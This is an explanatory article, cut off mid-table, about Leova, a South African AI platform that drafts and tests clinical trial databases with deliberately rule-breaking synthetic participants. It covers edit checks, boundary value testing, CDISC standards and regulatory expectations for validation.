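# Leova, the South African AI platform for testing clinical trial databases, and its second place in the 2026 CDISC AI Innovation Challenge

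## What is a clinical trial database, and why is it tested before a trial starts?

In October 2026 Leova, a South African artificial intelligence (AI) platform, took second place in the AI Innovation Challenge run by the Clinical Data Interchange Standards Consortium (CDISC), a non-profit that sets standards for clinical research data. BioInformatiCo, a clinical data management company in Johannesburg, built Leova to draft the database for a clinical trial and then test it. The tests use synthetic participants, which are invented records that deliberately break the database's rules (Gibson, *Global recognition for SA-built AI platform*, 2026).

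A clinical trial measures how a medicine, vaccine or other treatment affects the people who receive it. The trial's protocol specifies what to measure, in whom, when and how. Staff at the trial's sites, the hospitals and clinics that enrol participants, supply these measurements for the trial's database. Statisticians later use the database to compare the treatment groups, usually without meeting any participants, so they may not be able to tell when a number in it is wrong.

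For a long time, trial data was recorded on paper forms before it was entered in the database. Babre (2011), in *Electronic data capture*, described how investigators copied figures from the hospital file onto a form, visiting monitors compared the form with the file, and data entry staff typed each form in twice to catch errors. An electronic data capture (EDC) system removes most of these steps because site staff enter the data on screen themselves. One vendor's EDC system may serve hundreds of trials, but each trial needs its own screens and rules, and Virginia Commonwealth University (VCU) tells its research staff to expect a different system in every study. Turning a protocol into configured forms, fields and rules is called study build.

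### Who does the work

The sponsor, the company or institution responsible for a trial, often hires a contract research organisation, a firm that runs parts of trials for a fee, to handle the database. BioInformatiCo is one such firm. Its services include designing the forms, programming the rules, setting up the database, training the sites and resolving questions about the data. A data manager at such a firm turns the protocol into a specification and looks after the data until the trial closes. A database programmer uses the specification to configure the EDC system.

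The Society for Clinical Data Management publishes a handbook for the profession, *Good Clinical Data Management Practices* (2013), and has since reissued several chapters as separate articles. Some of the text dates from 2009, but the handbook and articles remain a good guide to how people build and test these databases by hand.

### One blood pressure reading, from protocol to dataset

Suppose a trial tests a new drug for high blood pressure. Its protocol requires a nurse to measure each participant's systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) before the first dose and again four weeks later.

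The trial's case report form is its set of data entry screens, with one form for each kind of information. *Design and Development of Data Collection Instruments* (2024), the handbook's chapter on these forms, lists as a minimum standard that they collect the data the protocol specifies. Here the vital signs form has a box for systolic pressure in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). The box is linked to a database field, which the programmer has defined as a whole number of up to three digits. The field has an edit check, a rule that flags an entry as missing, out of range or inconsistent with another entry. This one flags anything below 80 or above 200.

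At the week 4 visit, the nurse measures 128 but types 218. The edit check flags the value, and the system opens a query, which is a question to the site about that value. *Edit Check Design Principles* (2024), another chapter of the handbook, advises telling the site that the value is outside the expected range and asking it to confirm or correct the value, without giving the range. Giving the limits would hint at which answers would close the query.

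The nurse looks at the clinic notes, finds 128 and corrects the entry. The audit trail, a log that nobody can edit, keeps both numbers, the time of the change and the name of the person who made it. After the last participant's last visit, the data managers lock the database against further changes and export the dataset for analysis. A published protocol for a surgical trial, *Anal fistulotomy with one-stage shaped skin grafting for intersphincter anal fistulas*, describes the same process, with human reviewers raising queries in addition to the automatic ones.

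If the nurse had typed 182, the range check would have accepted it because the value is plausible. Only a comparison with the clinic notes would have revealed the error.

Queries also take up people's time. *Feasibility assessment of an EHR-integrated research platform for prospective data collection* reports 5,752 queries about individual fields in a cancer study that drew part of its data from electronic health records. The sponsor's staff raised 5,617 of them by hand, most often because a value was missing, and half of those took longer than 5.1 days to resolve. A badly written edit check adds unnecessary queries. If the programmer in the example had typed the upper limit as 20, every normal reading in the trial would raise a query.

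Other faults in the build would make the dataset wrong without any warning, even if the nurse did everything right. A field only two digits long could cut 128 down to 12, or an export program could file the week 4 reading under the first visit.

### The study build, stage by stage

A build starts from documents. Alay (2023), in *Delivering a clinical trial study build in an electronic data capture system*, names three: the protocol, a mock-up of the case report form, and an events schedule that sets out what happens at which visit. From these the data manager writes the specification. According to *Database Validation, Programming and Standards* (2024), the handbook's chapter on testing, the specification should give at least the following for every field:

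- its name and label, and the group of data it belongs to
- its type (whole number, decimal, text, date) and its length
- the meaning of any codes, such as 1 for "yes" and 2 for "no"
- the formula, if the system calculates the value from other fields

Form design comes next, followed by the edit checks. The contract research organisation Precision for Medicine recommends starting the check specifications only once the forms are stable and fully programmed. Each check refers to particular fields, so changing a field's name or list of answers can break every check that depends on it.

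User acceptance testing comes next, in which people check the finished database against its specification before anyone may enter real data. The testers are meant to be users, and THSTI's *Database Design, Development and User Acceptance Testing*, guidance from an Indian research institute, lists data entry operators, data managers, medical staff, the statistician and the principal investigator. The programmer corrects any faults the testers find, and they repeat the test.

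The testing chapter requires the team to finish and document all testing, and every responsible party to sign a final report, before a database goes into production. Regulators have their own expectations for these documents. At go-live, the team switches the database from test mode to production, and sites can begin entering participants.

The build usually changes after that day. If the sponsor amends the protocol to add, say, a blood pressure reading at week 8, the database needs a new visit, a new copy of the form and new edit checks, while sites go on using the old version. *Edit Check Design Principles* says that checks added or revised mid-trial should be tested in the same way as those built before the start. Changes can also come from outside the trial. *Changing platforms without stopping the train*, an account of data management in long-running trials, describes how data entry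 in the STAMPEDE trial performed poorly under a major update from a vendor. The vendor dropped support for the older version at the same time, and the trial team had to redevelop some of its screens.

### Edit checks and how people test them

Four kinds of edit check matter most here. A range check compares a value with fixed limits. A missing value check flags a required field that is empty. A consistency check compares two or more fields, sometimes on different forms. *Edit Check Design Principles* gives the example of a doctor noting a prescription on the side effect form when the medication form shows none. A visit timing check compares the date of a visit with the window in the protocol, which in the fistula trial is three days either side of each planned visit.

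Adding more checks does not always improve a database. The same chapter recommends them for safety data and the trial's key outcomes, but elsewhere suggests weighing a check's benefit against the work of writing it, testing it and answering the queries it raises. It also describes free text as better suited to human review.

To test a check, someone has to enter data that should set it off and data that should not. A fault can go either way, since a check may stay silent on a bad value or object to a good one. The entries closest to the limit are the most informative. For a blood pressure range of 80 to 200, the chapter wants the test data to include exactly 80 and exactly 200, neither of which should raise a flag, because a programmer who writes "less than 200" where the specification has "200 or less" produces a check that works for almost every value except that one. For the invented trial,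 the tests might look like this:

| Kind of check | Rule | Entries that should raise a query | Entries that should pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Systolic pressure lies between 80 and 200 mmHg | 79; 201 | 80; 128; 200 |
| Missing value | Systolic pressure has a value unless the nurse ticks "not done" | Empty field, box not ticked | Empty field, box ticked |
| Consistency | Diastolic pressure (the lower number) is below systolic pressure | 128 over 128; 128 over 140 | 128 over 82 |
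| Visit timing | The week 4 visit falls 25 to 31 days after the first dose | Day 24; day 32 | Day 25; day 28; day 31 |

Testers working by hand use such a table as a test script. THSTI's guidance describes a predefined document that lists each step, the expected result and what clearly counts as a pass or fail. The tester opens a dummy participant's record, types the value, checks whether the query appears and writes down the outcome. Scripts cover more than edit checks. *User Acceptance Testing*, guidance from Royal Papworth, a British heart and lung hospital, includes the layout of visits and the general working of the system. Testers should also export the dummy data and confirm that each value is in the right field, which is how they would find the 128 that became 12.

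The sponsor still has to do this testing even if a supplier has already tested the product. *Best Practice Recommendations*, written for systems in which patients fill in questionnaires electronically, tells sponsors to run their own acceptance tests against a requirements document that they have approved. The supplier's tests may show that the software works as its makers intended, but they cannot show whether the makers understood the protocol.

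The handbook's chapters disagree on how much evidence a tester must record. *Edit Check Design Principles* accepts a pass/fail column that the tester initials and dates. *Database Validation, Programming and Standards* treats a pass/fail box without a fuller record of the results as insufficient, and mentions screen prints as something an auditor hopes to find. Under the stricter standard, every row of the table above needs several entries and a record of each. A trial with 300 edit checks and five entries per check would need 1,500 entries, some of which would have to be repeated after each round of corrections. Testers under time pressure leave things out, and the testing chapter lists untested edit checks, data fields and workflows among the common risks. It also quotes the US Food and Drug Administration, which conceded in 2002 guidance that a developer "cannot test forever".

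### What a fault costs once enrolment has begun

Before go-live, a fault can be corrected and the database retested. Afterwards the database holds real records, and some of the data affected by the fault may be impossible to recover. If nobody recorded a patient's blood pressure at week 4, it cannot be measured at week 10. The notes may not help either, because with EDC the entry on the screen is sometimes the original record. *Edit Check Design Principles* gives this as a reason to have all edit checks in place before data collection starts.

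*"Daily Growth" Parenting Program Delivered via Ecological Momentary Intervention* reports an error in an Australian pilot trial of a parenting programme. The system sent the follow-up survey only to people who had completed the first survey within 15 minutes of the emailed invitation, so about half the participants never received the follow-up. The team removed the time limit midway through the trial. Testing the system with a dummy participant who took twenty minutes to answer would have exposed the problem before anyone enrolled.

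In a trial of workplace training on mental ill-health, *Effectiveness of a Brief Internet-Based Workplace Training Program to Support Help Seeking*, a planned update in February 2025 stopped the platform from sending six-month reminders for 41 days. While fixing this, the team found an older fault: nobody had programmed reminders for participants who had only partly completed the first survey. Forty-five invitations went out later than six months, and staff sent 146 reminders by hand. Both of these trials ran on online survey platforms, which are simpler than the EDC system of a large drug trial, but any build can contain the same mistakes (a wrong time limit, a forgotten group of participants).

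Haste is a common cause of database faults. The statisticians of ComFluCOV, a British vaccine trial during the Covid-19 pandemic, wrote in *Working under short timescales to deliver a national trial* that with more time they would have stopped the database from accepting the same participant number twice. They built that rule into their next vaccine trial. The check is elementary, but it can't make up for weak procedures elsewhere in a trial. *When randomisation goes horribly wrong* (Yelland, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial whose database did refuse duplicate numbers. A staff member had assigned several people to treatment from the same line of a list, so the coordinator made up new numbers to get them past the check and kept no record of which number belonged to which person. Nobody could establish afterwards whether those participants had received the treatment meant for them.

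Figures for the time lost to database changes come mainly from one survey. Harper, Smith and colleagues (2021) analysed 194 responses that the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development and IBM Watson Health gathered in autumn 2020. Respondents named changes to a live database as their biggest difficulty. According to ACRP's *Mid-Study Updates Pose Major Challenge to Clinical Trial Timelines* (2021), the average trial goes through four planned and four unplanned updates, and each adds about 30 days. That would lengthen the average trial by eight months, which is hard to believe. The 30 days may be closer to the time an update takes than to the delay it causes. CenterWatch's *Most Trial Companies Satisfied with Their EDC Solutions and Providers, Survey Shows* supports this reading, reporting that an update takes about half as long as the original release, which took 69 days on average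 from protocol approval.

The financial cost of a database fault is harder to estimate. CenterWatch's *Protocol amendments come at a high cost* (2016) gives a median direct cost of $141,000 for a substantial amendment in a phase II trial and $535,000 in phase III, the large trials that usually come last before approval. Those sums cover the whole amendment, of which the database is one part, and many database faults need no amendment. They are a better guide to the cost of changing a trial under way than to the cost of a faulty edit check.

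### The CDISC standards

If every trial made up its own field names, programmers would have to write every form and edit check from scratch. CDISC publishes standards that reduce this work, and three of them are relevant to the study build.

CDASH (Clinical Data Acquisition Standards Harmonization) covers data collection. It provides standard questions and field names for the case report form, so that systolic blood pressure is recorded in much the same way across trials. A team can then keep a library of forms with edit checks already attached, which *Edit Check Design Principles* recommends to save programming time. BioInformatiCo follows CDASH when it sets up a database.

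SDTM (the Study Data Tabulation Model) sets out standard tables for the data that a sponsor submits to a regulator. The nurse's reading becomes one row in the table of vital signs, with columns for the participant, the visit, the test, the result and the unit. The closer a form keeps to CDASH, the less work it takes to fill that row.

The Unified Study Definitions Model (USDM) is a standard for describing the protocol itself. Most protocols are long text documents, and a person has to read one to learn that the week 4 visit may fall three days early or late. In USDM, the visit, its planned day, its window and the measurements due are separate linked items that software can look up. Older protocols have to be converted to USDM first. The software company Faro (2025) won a category of the previous year's CDISC challenge with an AI system that converts them and collects the results in a searchable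 library.

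## What did Leova win, and who built it?

BioInformatiCo entered Leova in Use Case 1 of the 2026 challenge, a category for AI systems that create synthetic data to automate testing, and finished as runner-up. *South Africa’s Leova Uses AI to Test Clinical Trial Databases* (2026), an article on AfricaBusiness.com, cites CDISC's official results for this placing. CDISC names a winner and a runner-up in each category, and the winner in this one was Syn2Real, a joint entry by the Swiss drug company Novartis and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business.

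Earlier reports left out the category. Gibson wrote that Leova had placed second in the challenge, and Whitehead (2026), in *South African AI platform Secures Global Recognition For Unique Tool*, wrote that it had placed second "in an international AI challenge". The company did the same in its October statement, in which Shirley Collie, BioInformatiCo's founder and chief executive, called "placing second in the CDISC AI Innovation Challenge" an important endorsement.

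BioInformatiCo was a runner-up, so "second" is a fair description, but it was not the only runner-up. Zifo (2026), which makes software and data systems for scientific research, announced that it was one too, for an AI system that helps with clinical reporting. Its announcement came more than three weeks before Gibson's article and is dated 25 September, so CDISC had told at least some entrants their results by that date.

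### How the challenge works

CDISC holds the challenge every year and changes the categories. More is known about the 2025 round because two of the successful companies described it. That round had three use cases. Faro won one with its protocol library. Zifo (2025) entered all three and was runner-up in two. One of these entries used the USDM protocol standard to help design studies. The other dealt with traceability, the ability to follow a figure in the final results back through the datasets and the case report form to the protocol.

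Zifo also published some of the judges' comments. The judges liked the first entry's design, intuitive workflows and potential value to the industry, and praised the second's ambitious scope and inventive use of standards. These comments read like praise for a promising design and include no measured results, such as hours saved or errors found. Zifo presumably chose the most flattering remarks, so the judges may have considered such results as well.

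CDISC invited both companies to present their software at its US conference in Nashville that October. Neither company mentioned a cash prize.

Neither Gibson nor the AfricaBusiness.com article gives the judges' names, the criteria or the number of entries for 2026. The number of entries would help most in judging the result, since second place is a bigger achievement in a larger field.

Recognition from CDISC is useful to a company that sells data services. According to Clinical Leader's *Why Clinical Data Standards Matter In An AI-Driven World*, regulators in the United States and Japan now require drug submissions to follow CDISC standards. Most large sponsors therefore know the organisation. BioInformatiCo is a CDISC member. But CDISC is not a regulator, and a place in its challenge does not certify Leova for use in a trial.

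### The winning entry

Novartis and AWS do not appear to have published a description of Syn2Real. Its category implies that it uses AI to generate synthetic data for automated testing, as Leova does, but there is no basis for saying where it did better than Leova.

The two companies also work together on other clinical trial software. According to AWS, Novartis uses its cloud to run an "Intelligent Decision System" that simulates how a trial will run using digital twins (computer models of a real process). Simulating a trial is a different task from testing a database, but the collaboration shows that BioInformatiCo lost to a partnership with far more money and computing power than a specialist firm in Johannesburg is likely to have.

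### BioInformatiCo's origins and clients

BioInformatiCo started during the Covid-19 pandemic. Its aim was to develop local capacity in clinical data management in Africa, according to its profile on the trade website Clinical Trials Arena. According to its entry on the website of Medidata, a large supplier of EDC systems, the company came out of a public-private partnership with the South African Medical Research Council (SAMRC), the national body for medical research. Neither page has details of what the council contributed. Clinicians lead the data management team, which works alongside engineers and statisticians.

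The largest trial in the company's profile is Ubuntu, a phase III trial of Covid-19 vaccination with more than 14,000 participants at 47 sites in Africa. BioInformatiCo transferred the trial's data midway through the study and has handled all of its data management since. It then helped launch the database for a tuberculosis sub-study with 6,000 participants. The company says it has built up local capacity at 47 sites in seven African countries. Ubuntu also has 47 sites, so it may account for most or all of them.

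One faulty edit check in a trial like Ubuntu could affect dozens of sites, so a company working at this scale has good reason to test its databases thoroughly. Gibson says BioInformatiCo developed Leova within its existing trial work, which now ranges from first-in-human studies to phase III and covers vaccines against HIV, tuberculosis, Ebola and Covid-19.

Another client was the BRILLIANT consortium, a group of African scientists working towards an HIV vaccine with a $48 million agreement from the US Agency for International Development (USAID). Its leader, Glenda Gray, told Clinical Trials Arena that she wanted a vaccine designed and made in Africa to reach its first volunteer within five years. Gray said African laboratories had done plenty of research on HIV but had little experience of developing and manufacturing vaccines. Subtype C of the virus predominates in southern Africa, while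 east Africa has a mixture of A, C and D, so a vaccine designed around the subtypes common on another continent may not suit either region.

Gray said such a programme needs good data management because the researchers have to see side effects as they occur and combine clinical records with laboratory measurements of each participant's immune response. Gray also said they expect to test a series of vaccines and choose the best, which they can do only if every trial measures safety and immune response in the same way.

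Asked about BioInformatiCo, Gray said that most data management systems came from richer countries and were "incredibly expensive", so African researchers had been unable to afford high-quality data management. She said a local company would cost less and let them own and control their data. She gave no prices, and she was not neutral, because she led a project that used BioInformatiCo, but her answer explains why the consortium wanted a local supplier.

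Gray has ties to much of the company's early business. She leads BRILLIANT, is a former president of the SAMRC, the company's founding partner, and helps to lead the HIV Vaccine Trials Network, for which BioInformatiCo manages the Ubuntu data. Because these clients are so closely linked, international recognition could do much to help the company find work elsewhere.

### The cuts in US funding

BioInformatiCo's early clients also shared a funder, the US government, and every project named in the company's profile depended on it. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of medical research, supports the HIV Vaccine Trials Network and its Covid-19 counterpart, which ran Ubuntu. USAID paid for BRILLIANT.

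In January 2025 the US government froze most of its foreign aid, and BRILLIANT lost its USAID funding. The NIH also barred South Africa from its research funding, a ban it lifted in August 2026. Money has been slow to return, and in October Gibson said universities and research organisations still faced shortfalls and uncertainty over grants, with HIV programmes, clinical studies and research infrastructure hit especially hard.

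In its October statement, BioInformatiCo presents Leova as a partial answer to these cuts, because automating database preparation saves hours and money. Collie sensibly added that automation "cannot replace sustainable funding or specialist expertise". A cheaper database helps a trial that has lost part of its budget, but not one that has lost its sponsor. The company does not say in the statement how much of its own income it lost.

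### Plans for expansion

In October BioInformatiCo said it would soon open a US site and was talking to sponsors in Europe and Australia. It also planned to open a seed funding round, an early sale of shares to outside investors, "in the coming months" to pay for Leova's further development and commercial growth. New clients abroad would make the company less dependent on US grants for African research, although it did not give this as its reason for expanding.

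A sponsor hires BioInformatiCo, whose data managers, clinicians and programmers use Leova and check its output. The company does not license the platform for customers to run themselves. Growth will therefore probably require more specialists as well as more software, and the company may have to spend some of the new money on hiring. On 5 December 2026, *South Africa’s Leova Uses AI to Test Clinical Trial Databases* still listed the US site and the funding round as plans.

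## How does Leova build and test a database?

According to *South Africa’s Leova Uses AI to Test Clinical Trial Databases*, Leova converts the trial protocol into a structured study model, then uses the model to generate specifications and test scenarios.

Data managers, clinicians and database programmers share the work of interpreting the protocol, reviewing the forms and rules, configuring the database and checking the test results. The article does not match each task to a profession, so the last column of the table follows the usual division of work at a contract research organisation.

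| Step | Input | Output | Likely checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model the study | Protocol | Structured study model | Data manager, with a clinician |
| Write the specification | Study model | Draft forms, edit checks and test scenarios | Data manager; clinician for medical limits |
| Build the database | Specification | Configured EDC system | Database programmer |
| Run the tests | Test scenarios and the built database | Synthetic records and the database's response to each | Data manager; programmer for faults in the build |
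| Sign off | Test results and corrections | Approved database with its test evidence | Data manager, then the sponsor |

### From protocol to study model

A structured study model breaks the protocol into linked items that software can look up, such as the week 4 visit in the blood pressure trial and the reading due at that visit. CDISC's USDM standard does the same, but Leova may use its own format.

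The conversion can also expose problems in the protocol. Gibson says Leova is meant to help teams find "protocol inconsistencies" early. Suppose the schedule at the front of the protocol puts the second reading at week 4 and a later paragraph puts it at week 6. A person could read both pages and miss the conflict, but the model requires one planned day for the visit, so someone has to choose, and that should be the sponsor. If the software picked a week without telling anyone, it would hide the conflict, and the choice could be wrong.

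Mistakes at this first step are especially dangerous because Leova derives both the specification and the tests from the model. If the model wrongly places a visit at week 6, Leova will specify that visit, test for it and report a pass. A data manager can catch the error by comparing the model with the protocol before it reaches the specification and tests.

### Forms, edit checks and test scenarios

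The model cannot supply everything a specification needs. A protocol rarely states which blood pressures the database should accept without a query, so the limits have to come from a library of standard checks, an AI system's suggestion or a clinician. Limits of 80 and 200 may suit outpatients but could produce many pointless queries in a trial of intensive care patients. The clinicians who lead BioInformatiCo's data management team are well placed to notice this. The data manager must separately check whether the forms collect everything the protocol asks for.

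Each test scenario pairs a synthetic participant with the response the database should give, such as a query about a systolic pressure of 201.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the European Union, says in its *Guideline on computerised systems and electronic data in clinical trials* that each test case should include the expected result and be approved before it is run. Otherwise a tester could see what the database does and then decide that the response was correct.

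### Building the database

It is not clear how much of the build Leova does by itself. Gibson writes that the platform "builds the database", while the AfricaBusiness.com article lists configuring the database as one of the specialists' tasks. Both could be true if Leova produces a draft configuration that a programmer loads into the EDC system and completes.

In either case, a person or a program has to translate the specification into the settings of a particular EDC system. A rule can be lost in this step, as happened in the company's demonstration.

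### A score of 33 out of 30

Once the build is ready, software enters the synthetic participants' data. In BioInformatiCo's demonstration, one test record had a score of 33 on a scale with a maximum of 30. The database accepted the score because the build had no check on the upper limit.

Reading the specification would not have revealed this fault. A specification describes what the database should do, and the "0 to 30" rule was correct there. The fault arose later, when the rule was not built into the working system.

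An ordinary test record would not have revealed the missing rule either. A database accepts a score of 25 whether or not it has an upper limit, so only a score above the limit, such as 33, can show whether the rule is there. A programmer could have compared the finished build with the specification line by line, but would have had to notice that one rule was absent, possibly among hundreds. Even then, the comparison would show only that a rule exists, whereas entering 33 also tests whether it works.

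In a live trial, a nurse could easily type 33 instead of 23, and the error might go unnoticed until a statistician found the impossible score.

The demonstration shows why broken records are useful, but it is an easy case. A fixed upper limit is about the simplest rule a database can have, and a human tester with a good script would also have tried a score above 30. It is unclear from the article whether the check was missing by accident or the company had removed it to show how the test works. If the company removed it, the example is not evidence of how often such gaps occur in real builds.

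### Review, correction and sign-off

An unexpected result can occur even when the database is correct. If the database accepts a score of 33, the build may lack a check, the test scenario may have the wrong maximum, or the software may have typed the score into the wrong field. Someone has to find out which. The programmer corrects a fault in the build, while a wrong scenario goes back to the data manager, who may need a clinician to confirm how the scale works.

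The team then repeats the test. Correcting one rule can break another, so it is safest to rerun every test, including those the database has already passed. EMA expects teams that skip the already-passed tests to document why. Repeating everything by hand is tedious, so software that enters the records itself is probably most useful at this stage.

BioInformatiCo's workflow ends with test evidence and a formal sign-off. EMA's guideline suggests that this evidence should include the version of the software under test, the steps, the expected and actual results, and the identity of the person or automatic tool that ran the test. EMA also wants any difference between the test copy of the database and the live one documented and assessed. A test that passes in the copy may fail in the live database if their settings differ.

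EMA advises that, where possible, someone other than the author of a test case should run it, because a second person may notice what the first misunderstood. Leova both generates the scenarios and runs them, so the second opinion has to come from the specialists. Their review adds very little if they only read through a list of passed tests and sign it without consulting the protocol.

### Traceability

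Traceability is the recorded link from a sentence in the protocol to a rule, a test and a result. For the score of 33, the full chain might look like this, with the protocol's wording and the last step invented for illustration:

1. Protocol: "Site staff will record the participant's score (0 to 30) at every visit."
2. Rule: flag any score below 0 or above 30.
3. Test: enter 33 and expect a query.
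4. First result: the database accepts 33, so the test fails.
5. Second result: after the programmer adds the check, the database raises a query and the test passes.

With such a chain for every requirement, a data manager can list the requirements that have no test, and an auditor can trace any rule back to the reason it exists. EMA expects teams to keep these links up to date as requirements change, and allows software to maintain them.

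The links are particularly useful when a sponsor amends the protocol. If a new version of the scale has a maximum of 40, the team has to find every form, edit check and test that depends on the old maximum. Without recorded links, somebody has to search for these and may overlook a check on another form that uses the same score.

BioInformatiCo also aims to carry the links through to the datasets that come out of the database.

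However, a link does not prove that the rule is right. If Leova misread the maximum as 35, it could still link the sentence to the rule, the rule to a test with a score of 36, and the test to a pass, but the database would wrongly accept 33. Traceability does let a reviewer quickly compare the sentence with the rule and see that they differ.

### What is not public about the technology

Neither Gibson nor the AfricaBusiness.com article names the AI models inside Leova, the company that makes them, or the EDC systems Leova supports. BioInformatiCo says in its trade profile that it selects a system to suit each trial and sponsor, so Leova would need to work with several systems to be useful across the company's business. In a listing on the website of Medidata, an EDC supplier, BioInformatiCo says it combines AI with human expertise, but this doesn't establish that Leova works with Medidata's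 software.

It is also unknown which steps use AI and which use ordinary programs that follow fixed instructions. A language model is well suited to reading a protocol written in prose, while an ordinary program could type a value into a field and check whether a query appears without AI.

The difference affects how far a team can rely on a repeated test. Fixed code given the same scenario will enter the same record every time. A language model asked twice for a set of difficult participants may generate two different sets, and a database that failed the first could pass the second without anyone having corrected it. A team could avoid this by having the AI draft the scenarios once, a person approve them, and fixed code run the saved versions. This would also fit EMA's request for approval in advance. Whether Leova works this way is not public.

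It is also unclear how the synthetic records get into the database. Software can fill in the screens as a nurse would, or load many records at once through an import function. Importing is faster but may bypass checks that run only when someone types on a form. A team that tested only by import could miss a fault that every site would encounter on the first day.

Leova could contain errors. BioInformatiCo says in a profile that its validation strategy covers software it has developed as well as software it buys, but the profile is older than the award and does not mention Leova. Results from testing Leova on database builds with known faults would be much more informative than one demonstration.

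### Who answers for errors

BioInformatiCo sells Leova as a service, so its own staff do most of the work of reviewing the draft forms, investigating failed tests and deciding when the database is ready. The sponsor receives a tested database. If BioInformatiCo licensed Leova as software, the customer's staff would have to do this work.

The sponsor is still ultimately responsible for that database and the reliability of its data under the main international guideline on running trials. The guideline is published by the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together regulators and drug companies. It lets a sponsor transfer any of its trial activities to a service provider, but not the ultimate responsibility for them. A written agreement must list the activities the provider takes on, and the sponsor keeps any that it leaves out.

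If the tests had missed the missing upper limit and sites had entered impossible scores for six months, BioInformatiCo would have to tell the sponsor, because ICH expects providers to report incidents that might affect participants' safety or the trial's results. The contract would determine whether BioInformatiCo also had to pay for the repair. A regulator, however, would question the sponsor, and the software's failure to catch the error would not be a good excuse for either company.

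Because BioInformatiCo both operates Leova and checks its output, a careful sponsor will want to do its own checks. ICH says sponsors should have access to a provider's procedures and performance figures, and should oversee any work the provider subcontracts. If Leova sends protocols to another company's AI model, the sponsor may need to ask about that company too.

Sponsors can also demand documents that the public cannot see. EMA's *Notice to sponsors on validation and qualification of computerised systems* (2026) covers databases that a sponsor buys as part of a service, including those built for a single trial. It requires sponsors to give inspectors access to the validation documents, whoever did the work. If a supplier refuses, sponsors must not use its system in a trial. BioInformatiCo can withhold Leova's design from the press, but a European sponsor would need to see how the company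 had specified and tested the database before relying on it.

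## How can invented participants reveal faults, and which faults do they miss?

An invented participant reveals a fault when the database responds incorrectly to their record. A test therefore needs both an input and a way to judge the result, according to *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a paper on checking software that AI agents produce. Testers have long-established methods for choosing inputs, but judging the result is harder, especially if one AI model writes both the database's rules and the tests.

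BioInformatiCo has not said publicly how Leova chooses its records, but the general technique is older than Leova, and other groups have measured how well parts of it work.

### Two kinds of synthetic data

The term "synthetic data" has two meanings with almost opposite requirements. In programming, it means entirely simulated data that is used for testing and need not resemble the real world. *Synthetic Data in Healthcare and Drug Development* (Pasculli, Virgolin and colleagues, 2025) cites the US Census Bureau for this meaning. In medical research, the term can also mean data that imitates real patients. The US Food and Drug Administration's definition mostly covers this second kind, describing artificial data that generally reproduces the structure and relationships in patient data without containing information about any real person.

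Researchers may use invented patients to share a dataset without exposing anyone's records, or to fill out a comparison group. An invented patient with a blood pressure of 900 would spoil such a dataset but would be a good test of a range check. Leova came second to Syn2Real in the CDISC category for testing.

Some trial researchers confusingly call a comparison group "synthetic" when it consists of real patients from earlier trials or health records. Pasculli and colleagues argue that this usage is incorrect.

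### Values at the edge of a rule

Suppose a protocol admits people aged 18 to 55 at their first visit and requires a second visit 28 days later, give or take 3 days. The database should accept ages from 18 to 55 and second visits 25 to 31 days after the first, and raise a query about any other age or visit date.

Now suppose the upper age limit should include 55, but the programmer writes "under 55". A 60-year-old correctly triggers a query and a 30-year-old correctly doesn't, so both tests pass. The rule is wrong only at 55, where it raises a query about an age it should accept, so a tester has to enter exactly that age to find the mistake.

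As with the blood pressure limits, the most informative values are those on either side of each limit. For the age rule, these are 17 and 18, and 55 and 56. For the second visit, they are days 24 and 25, and days 31 and 32. Choosing inputs this way is called boundary value analysis, and *Boundary Value Test Input Generation Using Prompt Engineering with LLMs* (2025) explores how language models can do it.

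Values far beyond a limit are still useful, but they reveal cruder faults. The score of 33 in BioInformatiCo's demonstration revealed that a scale's maximum of 30 was missing. If the programmer had instead set the maximum at 31, the database would have raised a query about 33 and the tester would have missed the error. Only a score of 31 would have revealed it.

Date rules can also fail because the software miscounts days. Suppose it treats the day of the first visit as day 1 instead of day 0. A second visit 28 days later is then counted as day 29, which is still inside the window, so a tester who tried only this typical case would miss the error. But the database now accepts visits from 24 to 30 days after the first, instead of 25 to 31. Two of the four boundary values expose the error, because the database wrongly accepts day 24 and wrongly flags day 31.

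### Why realistic records test poorly

Realistic participants mostly obey the rules, so they seldom trigger an edit check. If 1% of records break a particular rule, the chance that a random record obeys it is 0.99. The chance that 50 random records all obey it is 0.99 multiplied by itself 50 times:

0.99^50 ≈ 0.605

So there is about a 60% chance that none of 50 realistic records would break the rule, which would leave its ability to catch errors untested. In a database with 300 such rules, roughly 180 would never be broken. A tester would need 299 realistic records to have a 95% chance of breaking a particular rule at least once, but only one record if it were deliberately written to break that rule.

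Even when a realistic record breaks a rule, it may not reveal a fault in the check for that rule. A random participant who is too old for the trial might be 63, and a 63-year-old would still fail the check if its age limit were set a year too high.

Realistic records are better at finding rules that are too strict. If ages were spread evenly from 18 to 55, 50 valid participants would include at least one 55-year-old about 74% of the time, and that participant's record would expose the "under 55" mistake. Realistic records also show whether a site could enter a normal visit without repeated, pointless queries. A good test set therefore needs some of them, but they should not make up most of it.

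### Rules that join several fields

Many faults appear only when two or more fields have particular values together. Even the age rule usually depends on two fields, because the database calculates age from the date of birth and the date of the first visit.

A test participant born on 1 December 1970 is 55 at her first visit on 30 November 2026, so the trial can accept her, but she turns 56 the next day. A careless programmer might subtract her birth year from the visit year, get 56 and raise a query. Another might calculate her age correctly but do it again at the second visit, when she is 56, and raise a query then. A participant born in January 1971 would also be 55 at the first visit but would expose neither fault.

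The visit rule compares dates on two forms, and sites sometimes correct a date after entering it. A tester could enter two visits 28 days apart, then move the first visit four days earlier. The gap is now 32 days, so the database should raise a query. If the check runs only when someone saves the form for the second visit, no query will appear.

Testers cannot try every combination of values. Four boundary ages and four boundary days make only 16 participants, but ten fields with four values each make more than a million. Someone has to decide which fields affect one another, and the protocol is the best guide. Faults are also easier to trace when each participant breaks only one rule. If a participant is both 56 and a day late, and the database raises a single query, the tester must work out which rule triggered it and which one failed.

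### Planted faults

Four of the eight boundary values in the example are valid, so the database should accept them without raising a query. These values reveal false alarms. A database that queried every entry would catch every error but be useless, so any measure of a test set has to count false alarms as well as missed faults.

One way to measure a test set is to plant known faults in a copy of the database, run the tests and count how many faults they catch. Running the same tests on a correct copy shows whether they raise false alarms. The table compares three sets of test values on five planted faults.

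| Planted fault | Age 30; day 28 | Ages 10 and 60; days 10 and 50 | Ages 17, 18, 55 and 56; days 24, 25, 31 and 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper age limit is "under 55" | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Upper age limit is 65 | Missed | Caught | Caught |
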